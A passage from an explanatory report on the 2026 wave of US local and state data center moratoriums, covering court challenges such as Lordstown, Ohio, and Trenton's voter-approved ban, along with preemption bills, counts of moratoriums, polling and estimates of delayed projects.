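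Other legislators want to require community benefit agreements, contracts in which a developer promises things like local hiring, limits on water use or payments for infrastructure. A Michigan bill would block site plan approvals and utility connections until the operator had signed one, according to WilmerHale. In Congress, Representative Robert Bresnahan, a Republican, introduced a bill that would make such agreements a condition of federal data center tax credits. Either approach would give a small township more bargaining power than Saline Township had when it settled, and would make a developer's promises enforceable.

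### The federal moratorium bill

On March 25, 2026, the day Tulsa's council voted, Senator Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. It would halt construction of new data centers across the country until "legislation is enacted that safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical bill in the House on June 24. Neither has become law.

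The Sanders bill has quite a different purpose from the local moratoriums, because it addresses harm from what the computers do rather than from the building. A town council can end its moratorium once it has written rules on noise, water and setbacks. Under the bill, a developer who used no water, paid for every substation and built miles from the nearest house would still have to wait for Congress to regulate AI.

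The case for using data centers this way is that advanced AI depends on large numbers of chips, which need buildings and power, and that a government can see and stop construction more easily than a software project. Unlike a local halt, a national one would prevent developers from simply moving to another state. But companies could still build abroad or put faster chips into existing data centers. The stated ban also covers all new data centers, including those that have little to do with AI.

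The pause would give Congress a reason to act, since the industry would want it lifted. But it could last for years if Congress did not agree on AI legislation. South Carolina's proposed pause carries the same risk on a smaller scale.

### Who gets to decide

State pause bills can take power away from local governments too. Georgia, Michigan, South Carolina and Virginia considered bills that would have barred localities from approving data centers, including those whose residents wanted the tax revenue. Virginia's HB 1515 would have imposed a moratorium on every locality in the state, although localities there probably can't impose one themselves.

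Pennsylvania's HB 2533 would impose a three-year pause and authorize municipalities to prohibit data centers. That authority would remove the threat of an exclusionary zoning lawsuit like the one that pushed Saline Township, Michigan, into a settlement.

West Virginia has gone furthest in the other direction, with a 2025 law against local data center rules. Supporters of preemption can argue that a township considers the noise and traffic but not the benefits to the rest of the state, and that refusing a project only moves it somewhere else. Developers also prefer one set of rules to different ones in each county and city. But people who live near a data center bear most of the noise and the strain on local water, and a state agency has less reason to protect a particular well or neighborhood. In June 2026, New York's St. Lawrence County, where the Massena project would be built, passed a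 resolution affirming local authority over where data centers go. The county urged its towns to consider moratoriums but did not adopt a countywide one.

States can also limit local pauses without passing a new law. In Texas, for example, officials dispute whether counties have the power to adopt them.

The federal government has mostly tried to speed up its own approvals. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to shorten environmental reviews and permitting for large data centers and to make federal land available for them. The order can help a developer who needs a federal wetlands permit, for example, but it does not replace a town's zoning approval. A local moratorium can still stop a developer who has every federal permit.

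## Court challenges to moratoriums and bans

A developer blocked by a local moratorium can ask a court to strike it down or to exempt one project. Few of these suits had reached a final ruling by early December 2026, partly because some local governments settled or backed down first, as Saline Township, Michigan, did. The most important decision so far came in October, when the Ohio Supreme Court ruled that the village of Lordstown could stop reviewing a data center proposal it had received before changing its rules.

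### Can a moratorium stop a project already under review?

In February 2025, Bristolville 25 Developer bought industrial land in Lordstown, a village in northeast Ohio. It planned a $3.6 billion complex of four three-story data centers and sent the village a draft site plan on October 20. The zoning code allowed data centers there, but the council was already considering a ban. On October 21, Kellie Bordner, the zoning administrator, told the company that her office could not proceed until the council had decided, according to Marietta Times' *Village with data center moratorium won't have to consider site plan* (2026). The council passed the ban 6–0 on November 3.

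Bristolville asked the Ohio Supreme Court for a writ of mandamus, an order that compels officials to perform a legal duty. It argued that the village had to apply the zoning law in force on the day the plan arrived. The village replied that it was "not refusing" the plan and was only waiting for documents, as WFMJ's *Lordstown* reported.

The village then replaced the ban with a moratorium, which was easier to defend. In December its solicitor, Matt Ries, advised the council to repeal the ban and consider a 180-day moratorium instead. "I know this will be unpopular," Ries told residents, as Coupland reported in *Lordstown repeals data center ban* (2025). The council repealed the ban that night and adopted the moratorium in January. At the January meeting, Bristolville's lawyer asked for an exemption and did not get one. The council also voted down a contract of about $50,000 that would have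 started the site plan review, WFMJ reported. That vote made it hard to blame the delay on missing documents alone, but the village could now point to the moratorium, which suspended reviews.

The court ruled unanimously for Lordstown on October 20, 2026. Its reasoning depends on how the village handles applications, which Court News Ohio's *Village Can Reject Data Center Construction Application After Moratorium Imposed* (2026), the court's own summary, describes in detail:

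1. The developer shares its plans, and the village engineer and other officials review them.
2. The developer adds detailed plans for things like utilities, stormwater and safety, and officials point out any deficiencies in writing.
3. The planning and zoning commission votes on the final site plan.
4. If the commission approves it, the developer can apply for a zoning permit. Construction cannot begin without one.

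Bristolville had sent in a draft, so it was still at the first stage and could not yet file a permit application. It relied on *Gibson v. Oberlin*, a 1960 case about an apartment building, which held that an owner's right to a permit is secure "upon the filing of the application for the permit". The court said the company had misapplied *Gibson* and that the village had no duty to consider the proposal while the moratorium was in effect.

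The company also cited *Fairmount Center*, a 1941 case in which the court ordered a city to issue a permit. The owner in that case had previously held a permit, and the city had rezoned the land by emergency ordinance without following its established process. The court decided that the company had misapplied this case too, but councils that skip steps still risk an order like the one in *Fairmount Center*.

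The Lordstown ruling is narrower than Mayor Jackie Woodward suggested. She called it "a pretty significant victory" for every municipality in Ohio and said it lets each community decide what it wants, according to Coupland (2026), in *High court supports Lordstown leaders on data center*. The court indicated that the village might have had a duty to act if Bristolville had completed the steps for a permit application, so a developer who files early and completely could still win. The council had also repealed its ban by the time of the ruling, so the decision doesn't establish that a village can exclude data centers permanently.

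But the decision gives local officials considerable control over timing, because they run the preliminary review. A council that hears of a project early may be able to adopt a moratorium before the developer has any right to a permit. This weakens Thor Equities' position in its dispute with Urbana, which says it never received a completed site plan.

Another Ohio case may test the question Lordstown left open. The developer K-Nova II has asked the same court to make the village of Commercial Point process and vote on a site plan application despite an 18-month moratorium, according to Scioto Post's *Data Center Developer K-Nova Sues Commercial Point in Ohio Supreme Court*. If that application was complete, the village can't rely on the Lordstown ruling alone. No decision is on the public record yet.

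A moratorium can also fail to stop a project even when no one sues. WYSU (2026), citing the Columbus Dispatch, noted that Jerome Township, near Columbus, approved data center permits after its moratorium began.

### Lowell's agreement with Markley

Lowell, Massachusetts, tried to stop the growth of a data center that was already operating. The Markley Group moved into a former pasta factory there in 2015, encouraged by tax breaks worth an estimated $77 million over 20 years. Its 352,000-square-foot data center, which is surrounded by homes, is now the largest in the state. In March 2026 the city council unanimously adopted a 360-day ban on building or expanding data centers.

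Markley sued, and the city agreed to let the company proceed with expansion plans that predated the moratorium, according to the Boston public broadcaster GBH. As a result, no court decided whether the moratorium could have stopped those plans. The city kept the moratorium for later projects but gave up its main use, since many residents were objecting to Markley's expansion.

The residents had more success with the air permit. Several of them sued Markley and the state's environmental regulator, which had allowed the company to install more diesel generators. They argued that the regulator had not adequately considered the neighborhood's existing pollution. The regulator had dismissed their earlier appeal, apparently because it thought they lacked standing, the right to bring a case. On August 10 Judge C. William Barrett blocked the installation of four backup generators while the suit continues.

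The order is temporary and covers only part of the expansion, and the wider challenge to the permit was still pending, according to *Court Orders Markley to Pause Lowell Data Center Expansion* (2026), a release from the Conservation Law Foundation, which represents the residents. Jeff Markley, the company's chief executive, said that the judge had ruled on "a limited set of facts and arguments" and that he expected to win. Still, a challenge to an air permit doesn't depend on whether the developer's plans came before the city's moratorium, so it can apply to a project that the moratorium has to exempt.

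### Does the local government have the power?

In Texas, the dispute is whether a county can adopt a moratorium at all. Hood County's commissioners rejected one after a state senator threatened legal action. In early May 2026, Hill County officials voted 3–2 to halt data centers in unincorporated areas for a year.

RCM Hill, a company that held rights to buy 800 acres in Hill County, Texas, sued in federal court. Its main claim, according to K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026), is that Texas counties have only the powers that state law gives them, expressly or by necessary implication, and that these do not include the power to impose a moratorium on development.

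The company also wanted compensation. It said the moratorium had made its purchase rights worthless and was therefore a "taking", for which the US Constitution requires the government to pay. It offered two versions of this argument:

- **A per se taking.** If a rule leaves land with no economically viable use, the government owes compensation without any further balancing of interests.
- **A *Penn Central* taking.** If some use remains, the court weighs the owner's financial loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and the character of the government's action.

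A per se takings claim is hard to win against a temporary halt. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the US Supreme Court refused to treat moratoriums totaling 32 months around Lake Tahoe as automatic takings, and Hill County's moratorium was for 12 months. A *Penn Central* claim depends more on the facts, such as what RCM Hill had paid and what it knew. A small county might prefer not to risk losing, because it could have to pay damages as well as end the moratorium.

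Hill County repealed the moratorium in early June, about a month after adopting it. K&L Gates, which advises developers, says the quick repeal "appears to validate" the argument that counties lack the power to impose one. The repeal is only weak evidence of that, because the county may have wanted to avoid the cost of a lawsuit, and the original vote was 3–2, so one changed vote would have been enough to reverse it. No court has ruled on the question in this case.

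The county replaced the moratorium with a review process for large industrial projects. Developers must complete a checklist and disclose a project's effects on infrastructure, traffic and resources before they proceed. The review may slow a project without formally banning it, but K&L Gates questions whether the county has the authority to require the review either.

Hood County later won a lawsuit over two proposed data center campuses, Project Red and Project Yellow. The developers argued that the county had automatically approved their plans by failing to act within 30 days, the deadline under Texas law for development plans. The county answered that the developers had not submitted any of the documents the statute lists, such as a site plan or a preliminary plat (a map dividing land into lots). Judge Bryan Bufkin dismissed the suit in July, according to KTTZ's *Hood County judge dismisses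 lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers*. The companies had indicated they would appeal.

In Hood County, as in Lordstown, the developer lost because it had not filed the kind of document that would have obliged officials to act. The county can keep reviewing the two projects, but the ruling doesn't give it the power to refuse them or impose a moratorium.

### Is there an emergency, or a good enough reason?

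California counties clearly have the power to impose a moratorium. A lawsuit in Imperial County is testing what counts as an immediate threat under section 65858, the law that Monterey Park used.

The county's board of supervisors approved a data center of nearly 1 million square feet, which would be the largest in California and about four times the size of the one proposed in Monterey Park. The board then reversed its approval and adopted a 45-day countywide moratorium, which it later extended by 10 months and 15 days, to June 2027. The developer, Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing, sued in June 2026.

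Sebastian Rucci, who is both the developer and its attorney, told the court in July that the county was using a "manufactured emergency" to undo its own decision under public pressure. Judge Jeffrey Jones asked the county's lawyer what serious risk to residents justified the freeze. The county had said only that it wanted to study data centers further and knew about the community's concerns, according to Trellis' *California Judge Skeptical of County's Data Center Freeze*, a summary of a Courthouse News report.

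Those reasons look weak under California's statute. Imperial County was in a better position than Huntington Park, whose moratorium failed in court, because it had an actual project before it. But a pending project is not in itself a threat. Residents worried about the data center's demand for water and power in a farming region, and the county could have tried to use figures to show that approving the project would cause a shortage.

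Judge Jones did not rule at the hearing, and there is no public record of a final ruling. Judges' questions don't reliably predict their rulings, since judges often press the side they end up agreeing with. Even if Rucci wins, the project faces a separate suit by the City of Imperial over its environmental review. Residents were also collecting signatures for a countywide ban. Rucci says the project would employ about 2,500 people during construction and 100 permanently, and would raise tens of millions of dollars in taxes.

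Other states may require less than an emergency, but a council needs a reason beyond its residents' opposition. In 2017 a New York trial judge struck down a moratorium in Rockville Centre, on Long Island, that had blocked a proposal for four building lots. The village had no plans to consider zoning changes and was only responding to neighbors who disliked that one project, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Case Notes* (2018).

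The two cases set different requirements for a council. In Rockville Centre, a genuine plan to study the zoning might have saved the moratorium. In Imperial County, the county offered little besides a plan to study data centers, and the judge seemed to want evidence of harm. The same moratorium could therefore survive in one state and fail in another. A moratorium that promised no study, like many in Bommarito's collection, would be vulnerable in both.

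### Can voters impose a permanent ban?

In Trenton, a city in southwest Ohio, residents tried to ban large data centers by amending the city charter, mainly in response to an 880,000-square-foot project by Prologis, a California developer. The amendment would prohibit new data centers that use more than 25 MW, The Marietta Times reported. By Bommarito's range, a hyperscale building the size of the Prologis project would draw 176 to 352 MW, at least seven times the limit. A second data center was planned in the city and a third was possible, according to WYSU's *Data center ban in southwest Ohio city must go before voters* (2026).

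The first legal fight was over how many signatures the petition needed. The residents had 336 valid ones. Ohio's constitution requires signatures from 10% of a city's "electors", and the city council took this to mean 10% of its 8,197 registered voters, or 820. The residents said it meant 10% of the 1,277 people who had voted in the last municipal election, or 128. The council refused to put the amendment on the ballot, so the residents asked the Ohio Supreme Court for a writ of mandamus.

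On September 1 the court ruled for the residents. Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot* (2026) explains that another section of the constitution bases the required number of signatures on votes cast, and that a city cannot use its charter to set a higher requirement. Fewer than 16% of Trenton's registered voters voted in the 2025 election, so the threshold was very low. Local opponents elsewhere in Ohio can use the same rule to force a vote on a data center ban with a few hundred signatures.

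The amendment passed with 80% of the vote on November 3, the same day as Urbana's, according to unofficial results. Nissley reported that Prologis then sued in federal court, arguing that Trenton's ban is unconstitutional and cannot apply to a project that already has permits.

The argument about permits looks stronger. *Gibson* protects an owner who has applied for a permit, and Prologis had done more than apply. If Prologis wins on this point alone, the ban would still apply to later projects, much as Lowell's moratorium does. A ruling that the ban is unconstitutional would matter more because it could threaten similar charter amendments in other cities. The size of the majority won't help Trenton with either argument, since the federal constitution limits what voters can enact as well as what a council can.

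Residents also doubted that the city would defend the ban properly, since its council had tried to keep the measure off the ballot. *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer’s challenge* (Nissley, 2026) reports that they asked to join the case on November 19, arguing that Trenton and Prologis "actually share a common goal". Asking early may help them, since a similar request in Saline Township came too late.

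Residents of Wilmington, also in southwest Ohio, proposed a citizen initiative, rather than a charter amendment, to add data center regulations to the city's zoning code. On September 18 the Ohio Supreme Court ruled that the initiative could not appear on the November ballot, according to the Supreme Court of Ohio's *Daily Case Announcements Archive* (2026). The court's notice does not give its reasons, so the type of measure may not have decided the case. Residents said they would try again, according to Shakur's *Ohio Supreme Court blocks Wilmington data center ballot measure* (2026).

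A third method is a referendum, in which voters overturn something the council has already approved. In a case from Pickaway County, south of Columbus, the court ruled that a village official had no authority to reject a petition against a resolution involving the data center company EdgeConneX. But it left the county elections board to decide whether the resolution was "administrative", according to Court News Ohio's *Village Must Submit Data Center Referendum to County Board of Elections* (2026). An administrative action applies existing law to a particular case, and Ohio voters can't overturn one by referendum. Residents who wait until a council is approving a specific project may therefore be unable to challenge it this way.

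### What makes a moratorium more likely to survive

Lordstown is the only one of these places where a state's highest court has upheld a data center moratorium. The village benefited from acting early and from following its solicitor's advice to replace a ban with a temporary halt. Before deciding what its moratorium will cover, a council should therefore find out which filing creates a vested right in its state and whether anyone has made that filing.

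If a developer has already made that filing or holds permits, exempting the project may cost less than fighting over it. Lowell granted such an exemption, and its moratorium remained in place. But the exemption is politically damaging, because the project it protects is often the one that made residents ask for a moratorium.

A county or township also has to check its authority before adopting a moratorium. Hill County's moratorium had achieved little after a month, while Hood County defended its right to review projects under ordinary procedures. That power is narrower than a moratorium, but the county could cite a statute when a developer challenged it.

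The written reasons for a moratorium need to address the test that the state's courts apply. In California, they need to include evidence of an immediate threat, such as a utility's estimate that it could not supply both the data center and its existing customers. Elsewhere, a schedule for studying the problem and changing the code may be enough, as long as officials do not undercut it in public, as the supervisor of Hayes Township, Michigan, may have done.

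Lordstown's moratorium expires at the end of December 2026, almost a year after it began. The village repealed its ban, and its code still allows data centers on Bristolville's land. Unless the council extends the moratorium again or adopts new rules, Bristolville could then ask officials to resume reviewing its plan.

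## How far the pauses spread and what replaced them

By early October 2026, nearly 500 American towns, cities and counties had paused or banned data centers, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). That is a little over 1% of the country's approximately 39,000 counties, municipalities and townships, but the halts are concentrated where developers want to build. Published totals differ widely.

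### Counting the moratoriums

Bommarito's count is the best documented, though it stops at the end of April. Bommarito worked from about 4,400 documents, checked the results against 709 primary sources and removed duplicates, which left 222 moratoriums in 30 states. About 207 of the moratoriums mention data centers. The paper's abstract describes all 222 as enacted, but according to a footnote, the data include proposed and pending measures.

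Including proposals makes the total too high, but the inventory also missed many votes. It lists 34 moratoriums in Michigan, where MLive counted 51 at about the same time. If Bommarito missed a similar share in every state, the national total for data centers would have been about 310. This estimate is rough because small-town votes may be easier to find in some states than in others.

Ohio had the most moratoriums (35), followed by Michigan, Georgia (24) and North Carolina (19). Bommarito traces each cluster to one or more large proposals. In Georgia, Troup County adopted a 90-day halt in response to "Project West", a $9.7 billion campus that would need nearly 600 MW. Almost 900 residents came to one hearing in Monroe County.

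Not every state's total reflects the AI boom. Ten of Washington's 11 moratoriums mention cryptocurrency mining, and only four mention data centers. Iowa's county boards sometimes paused wind, solar and battery projects in the same vote as data centers.

Later counts come from news outlets and companies. Chang's (2026) *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* counts measures since 2023, most of them from 2026. Iceotope, which sells cooling equipment, covers only eight weeks in its blog post *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1* and calls its tracker "a working list rather than a census". Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* gives a figure alongside an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

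| Source | Period | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bommarito | To April 30, 2026 | About 207 | Local moratoriums that mention data centers, including proposed ones |
| Chang | 2023 to June 2026 | More than 300 | Temporary and permanent bans |
| Iceotope | June 2 to July 29, 2026 | At least 42 | New local bans |
| ABC 10 News San Diego | To October 7, 2026 | Nearly 500 | Towns, cities and counties with a moratorium or ban |
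| Tom's Hardware | To October 18, 2026 | More than 300 | Local moratoriums |

The two October figures may differ by almost 200, though the outlets published them within eleven days of each other. Local governments would have had to adopt about 13 new measures a week to raise the total from Bommarito's 207 to nearly 500 by October 7, but Iceotope's list contains about five a week. (The post gives the rate as "more than six", which doesn't match its own dates.) The higher total therefore probably includes many earlier votes in small places that other researchers had missed.

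Some totals count places that "have passed" a moratorium, so they may also include moratoriums that have ended. Hill County, Texas, repealed its moratorium after about a month, and a 90-day halt from early 2026 would have expired by summer unless the council extended it. Probably fewer than 500 moratoriums were therefore in force in October.

Counting states avoids some of these problems. The E&E News article *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had "moved to pause" data center construction. But that wording could include a council that had only started the process.

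### Public opinion

Gallup surveyed US adults from March 2, 2026, the day before Urbana's vote, to March 18, the day after Detroit's. It asked whether they would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI technology. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 7% were strongly in favor, 20% somewhat in favor, 23% somewhat opposed and 48% strongly opposed.

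In the same survey, Gallup (2026) found that only 53% opposed building a nuclear power plant nearby. That opposition has never exceeded 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001.

The Decoder's *Americans would rather live next to a nuclear plant* (2026) gives the results on data centers by party and sex, and Gallup published the same breakdown for nuclear plants:

| Strongly opposed to one nearby | AI data center | Nuclear plant |
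|---|---|---|
| All adults | 48% | 34% |
| Democrats | 56% | 42% |
| Republicans | 39% | 26% |
| Women | 55% | 46% |
| Men | 43% | 23% |

Democrats were more likely than Republicans to strongly oppose a data center or a nuclear plant, by about the same margin in each case. But almost as many Republicans strongly opposed a data center as Democrats did a nuclear plant. This helps explain why moratoriums passed in conservative farming townships as well as in Seattle and Baltimore. The gap between the two kinds of project was largest among men, who were far more willing to accept a nuclear plant than a data center.

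The wording may explain part of the difference. Gallup described the nuclear plant as a way to provide electricity, which everyone uses, and the data center as support for AI, which some people dislike for other reasons. Neither question mentioned size, taxes or jobs. Someone who opposes a data center nearby might still prefer strict rules to a moratorium.

Voters have been more hostile to data centers than the poll suggests. Monterey Park's ban won 88% of the vote and Trenton's won 80%, though voters in both cities had a specific project to oppose. By late September, 17 ballot measures on data centers had advanced during the 2026 election cycle and ten had failed to advance, according to *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) from Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition. Data Center Watch saw limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centers consistently decides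 elections.

Candidates still took the issue seriously. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) looked at the 20 major-party nominees for governor in ten states where companies plan to open many data centers in 2028. Nine wanted to pause new construction and 11 wanted to put conditions on it. Both groups were split about evenly between the parties.

National Republican leaders were less sympathetic. President Trump said communities opposing data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor", according to *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026). Yet Texas, under a Republican governor, later stopped issuing some of the permits data centers need.

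### Large cities and places with no proposal

Most moratoriums before March 2026 were in townships, counties and smaller cities. Oklahoma City adopted one in April and Baltimore in May. Seattle's council voted unanimously on June 9 to freeze large new data centers after receiving more than 98,000 emails, Iceotope reported.

*Data center moratorium fever for NC local governments* (Thomae, 2026) reports that Charlotte had also acted by June 11. Cleveland and Milwaukee followed later in the year. Denver was among the nearly 500 places in the October count.

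Oklahoma City, Baltimore, Seattle, Charlotte, Milwaukee and Denver together have more than 4 million residents, so these votes greatly increased the number of people living under a moratorium. The votes had less effect on the land available for hyperscale campuses, since most large cities have few sites of several hundred acres, as Detroit's planners pointed out. Oklahoma City is an exception because it covers about 600 square miles, much of it rural.

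Meanwhile, more governments acted before any developer had applied, as Boone had done. Data Center Watch lists several from the summer of 2026:

- Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium on June 16 because of Google's plans for Hermantown, Minnesota, just across the state line.
- Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused construction for 18 months on June 30 to write land-use and environmental rules.
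- Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium on August 3 after developers approached neighboring towns.
- Independence County, Arkansas, halted data centers through 2031 on August 10, citing its limited water supply.

The moratorium in Independence County will last more than five years, about twice as long as the 32-month moratorium that the US Supreme Court considered in *Tahoe-Sierra*. The county would have trouble arguing that it needs that long to write an ordinance. If the water supply can't support a data center, a permanent limit on water use would address the problem more directly.

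Google's project in Hermantown led Superior to vote for a moratorium, even though the city has no say over that project. The moratorium can keep a similar project out of Superior until the city has rules for it. A state moratorium in Minnesota wouldn't have protected Superior, which is in Wisconsin.

Some local governments, such as Lowell Township, Michigan, and Hood County, Texas, rejected a moratorium. But even short pauses elsewhere can make building data centers more expensive. Aton points out that developers now have to lobby hundreds of local governments and comply with many different sets of rules.

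### After the first deadline

Many councils, including those of Oklahoma City, Edmond and Broken Arrow, extended their moratoriums because they had not finished their new rules. In Iowa, Clayton County extended its moratorium through December 2026. Bommarito warns that saying "We needed more time" amounts to "an admission of inaction" and advises councils to start drafting permanent standards by the midpoint of a moratorium.

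Councils can build on existing guidance. *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) reports that Cuyahoga County, which includes Cleveland, published recommendations for its towns and cities in May 2026. The recommendations include tips for recognizing a data center application when the developer describes the project vaguely, for example as "light industrial", the label Hermantown used. But a town still has to adapt them to its own zoning code and hold hearings, and residents may reject the result, as they did in Mason, Michigan.

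Councils that wanted to keep data centers out usually finished sooner than those writing standards for them. Monterey Park banned data centers 89 days after its first moratorium vote, and Urbana repealed its permission for them after 105 days. Oklahoma City and Tulsa had been working on standards for about eight months by early December. A ban can be a single sentence, while standards require decisions about size, noise, water and distance from homes.

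Permanent bans remain a small minority, partly because many states restrict them. Data Center Watch reported that by September a Kentucky county had become the first in that state to adopt one. Councils in Michigan and North Carolina face a higher legal risk if they adopt a ban, so they have more reason to write standards.

Strict standards can have much the same effect as a ban. Bommarito writes that setbacks of 1,500 feet or more from property lines rule out wind and solar projects in many areas. A National Renewable Energy Laboratory study found that the strictest setbacks could cut the wind capacity a region can build by up to 87%, and solar capacity by up to 38%. Tulsa's planners have suggested a 1,500-foot setback for data centers, but measured from homes and other protected uses, which leaves more land available than measuring from every property line.

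States responded to local limits on solar power by taking over some of the decisions. New York, Michigan and several others let a state board approve large solar projects instead of the local government, and Illinois forbids local moratoriums on commercial solar farms in agricultural and industrial districts. West Virginia is so far the only state with a comparable law for data centers. If many towns replace their moratoriums with rules that few projects can meet, developers will have a stronger case for asking other legislatures to intervene.

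It is harder to tell how many moratoriums expired. A council has to vote to extend a moratorium or adopt new rules, and local reporters cover the vote. If the council does nothing, the moratorium ends and may go unreported.

### Blocked, delayed and relocated projects

News reports about the effect of local opposition usually rely on Data Center Watch. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed between January and March. Fortune (2026) puts the total for all of 2025 at 48 projects worth $156 billion. Fortune also reported in June that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later.

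The number of disrupted projects fell to 45, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). That was 40% fewer projects than in the first quarter, worth about half as much, even though many more councils were adopting moratoriums. If moratoriums were the main cause of the disruption, the total should probably have risen. It may have fallen because developers started to avoid hostile places, or because the first quarter was unusually bad.

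The figures cover local opposition of every kind, and a lawsuit or refused rezoning can stop a project where there is no moratorium. They also combine cancellations with delays. Uko's headline says that opposition "blocked" $68 billion in projects, but according to TechSpot, some were only delayed. Fortune reported more than 20 cancellations in the first quarter, which suggests that most of the 75 projects had not been canceled.

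Data Center Watch's public summary does not define "blocked" or "delayed", so a project that lost a month could count the same as one that lost a year. The group belongs to the company 10a Labs and sells its project-level data to people who want to know about political risk, so higher totals make its product look more necessary. Its website describes the work as "objective, fact-based, and nonpartisan", but outsiders can't easily check the totals without buying the data.

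SemiAnalysis, by contrast, estimated in September that local restrictions covered about 20 gigawatts of planned data centers but would delay only 1.5 gigawatts, Barkin and colleagues wrote. By October, the firm estimated that 2.3 of 21 gigawatts would be delayed, all in three projects. It expects 38 gigawatts to open in the United States in 2027, so the delayed projects equal about 6% of that year's new capacity.

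The firm checked each project and found that most moratoriums missed "the site, the permit, or the timeline", as Tom's Hardware put it. Tulsa's, for example, exempted Project Anthem. A moratorium that ends in December 2026 also would not delay a developer who doesn't need a building permit until mid-2027.

SemiAnalysis has an interest in the answer because it sells forecasts of data center construction, and its forecast of rapid growth would look less reliable if moratoriums caused long delays. Its method may also miss projects that developers have given up. Developers withdrew the $1 billion campus in Howell Township, Michigan, and the data center in Monterey Park, so neither would appear in a list of planned capacity waiting for a permit. The list would also omit projects that developers never proposed because a town had a moratorium.

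Both sets of figures can therefore be roughly right. Opponents have stopped or slowed many proposals, but the industry has so many others that total construction has barely changed.

Shortages of power and equipment also cause delays. In February the data firm Sightline Climate warned that as many as half of the world's data centers due in 2026 could be late, and found no sign of construction at projects totaling up to 11 gigawatts. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) lists limited power, scarce grid equipment and local opposition among the causes. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) disputes a similar claim about the United States and traces it to an article on Chinese electrical parts. Whatever the share of late projects, a delay in a town with a moratorium may have another cause.

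Iceotope argues that moratoriums move investment elsewhere, which is plausible, but the best evidence is indirect. Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia, the world's biggest data center market, in data center construction in the first half of 2026, according to research by the property firm CBRE (Vincent, 2026), even though several counties around Atlanta, including Douglas, DeKalb and Coweta, had adopted moratoriums in 2025. Some developers may have moved to neighboring counties, but many of the buildings were probably approved before the moratoriums began.

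CBRE also found that only 1.4% of the space in the main US markets was vacant. When space is that scarce, a developer who loses one site has a strong reason to look for another.

State permit freezes could affect construction more than the local moratoriums have. On August 3 Texas began an audit of the data centers and other large projects waiting to connect to its grid. On September 21 the state's environmental agency stopped issuing permits to data centers, including permits for on-site power plants. Oregon froze air and water-discharge permits for data centers from October 9 until July 2027.

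SemiAnalysis expects about 18 gigawatts of data center capacity to open in Texas in 2028, almost 30% of the national total. The Texas capacity is nearly as much as all the planned capacity the firm found under local moratoriums. Most projects due in 2028 had not started construction by November, while about three-quarters of those due in 2027 in the largest states had, so the 2028 projects are more exposed to moratoriums.

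The Texas grid operator plans to file its audit on December 10, but permitting won't restart automatically. The governor could restart it once the audit and a separate review of water use are complete. If the state waits until the legislature's regular session ends on May 31, 2027, the freeze on permits will have lasted about eight months.
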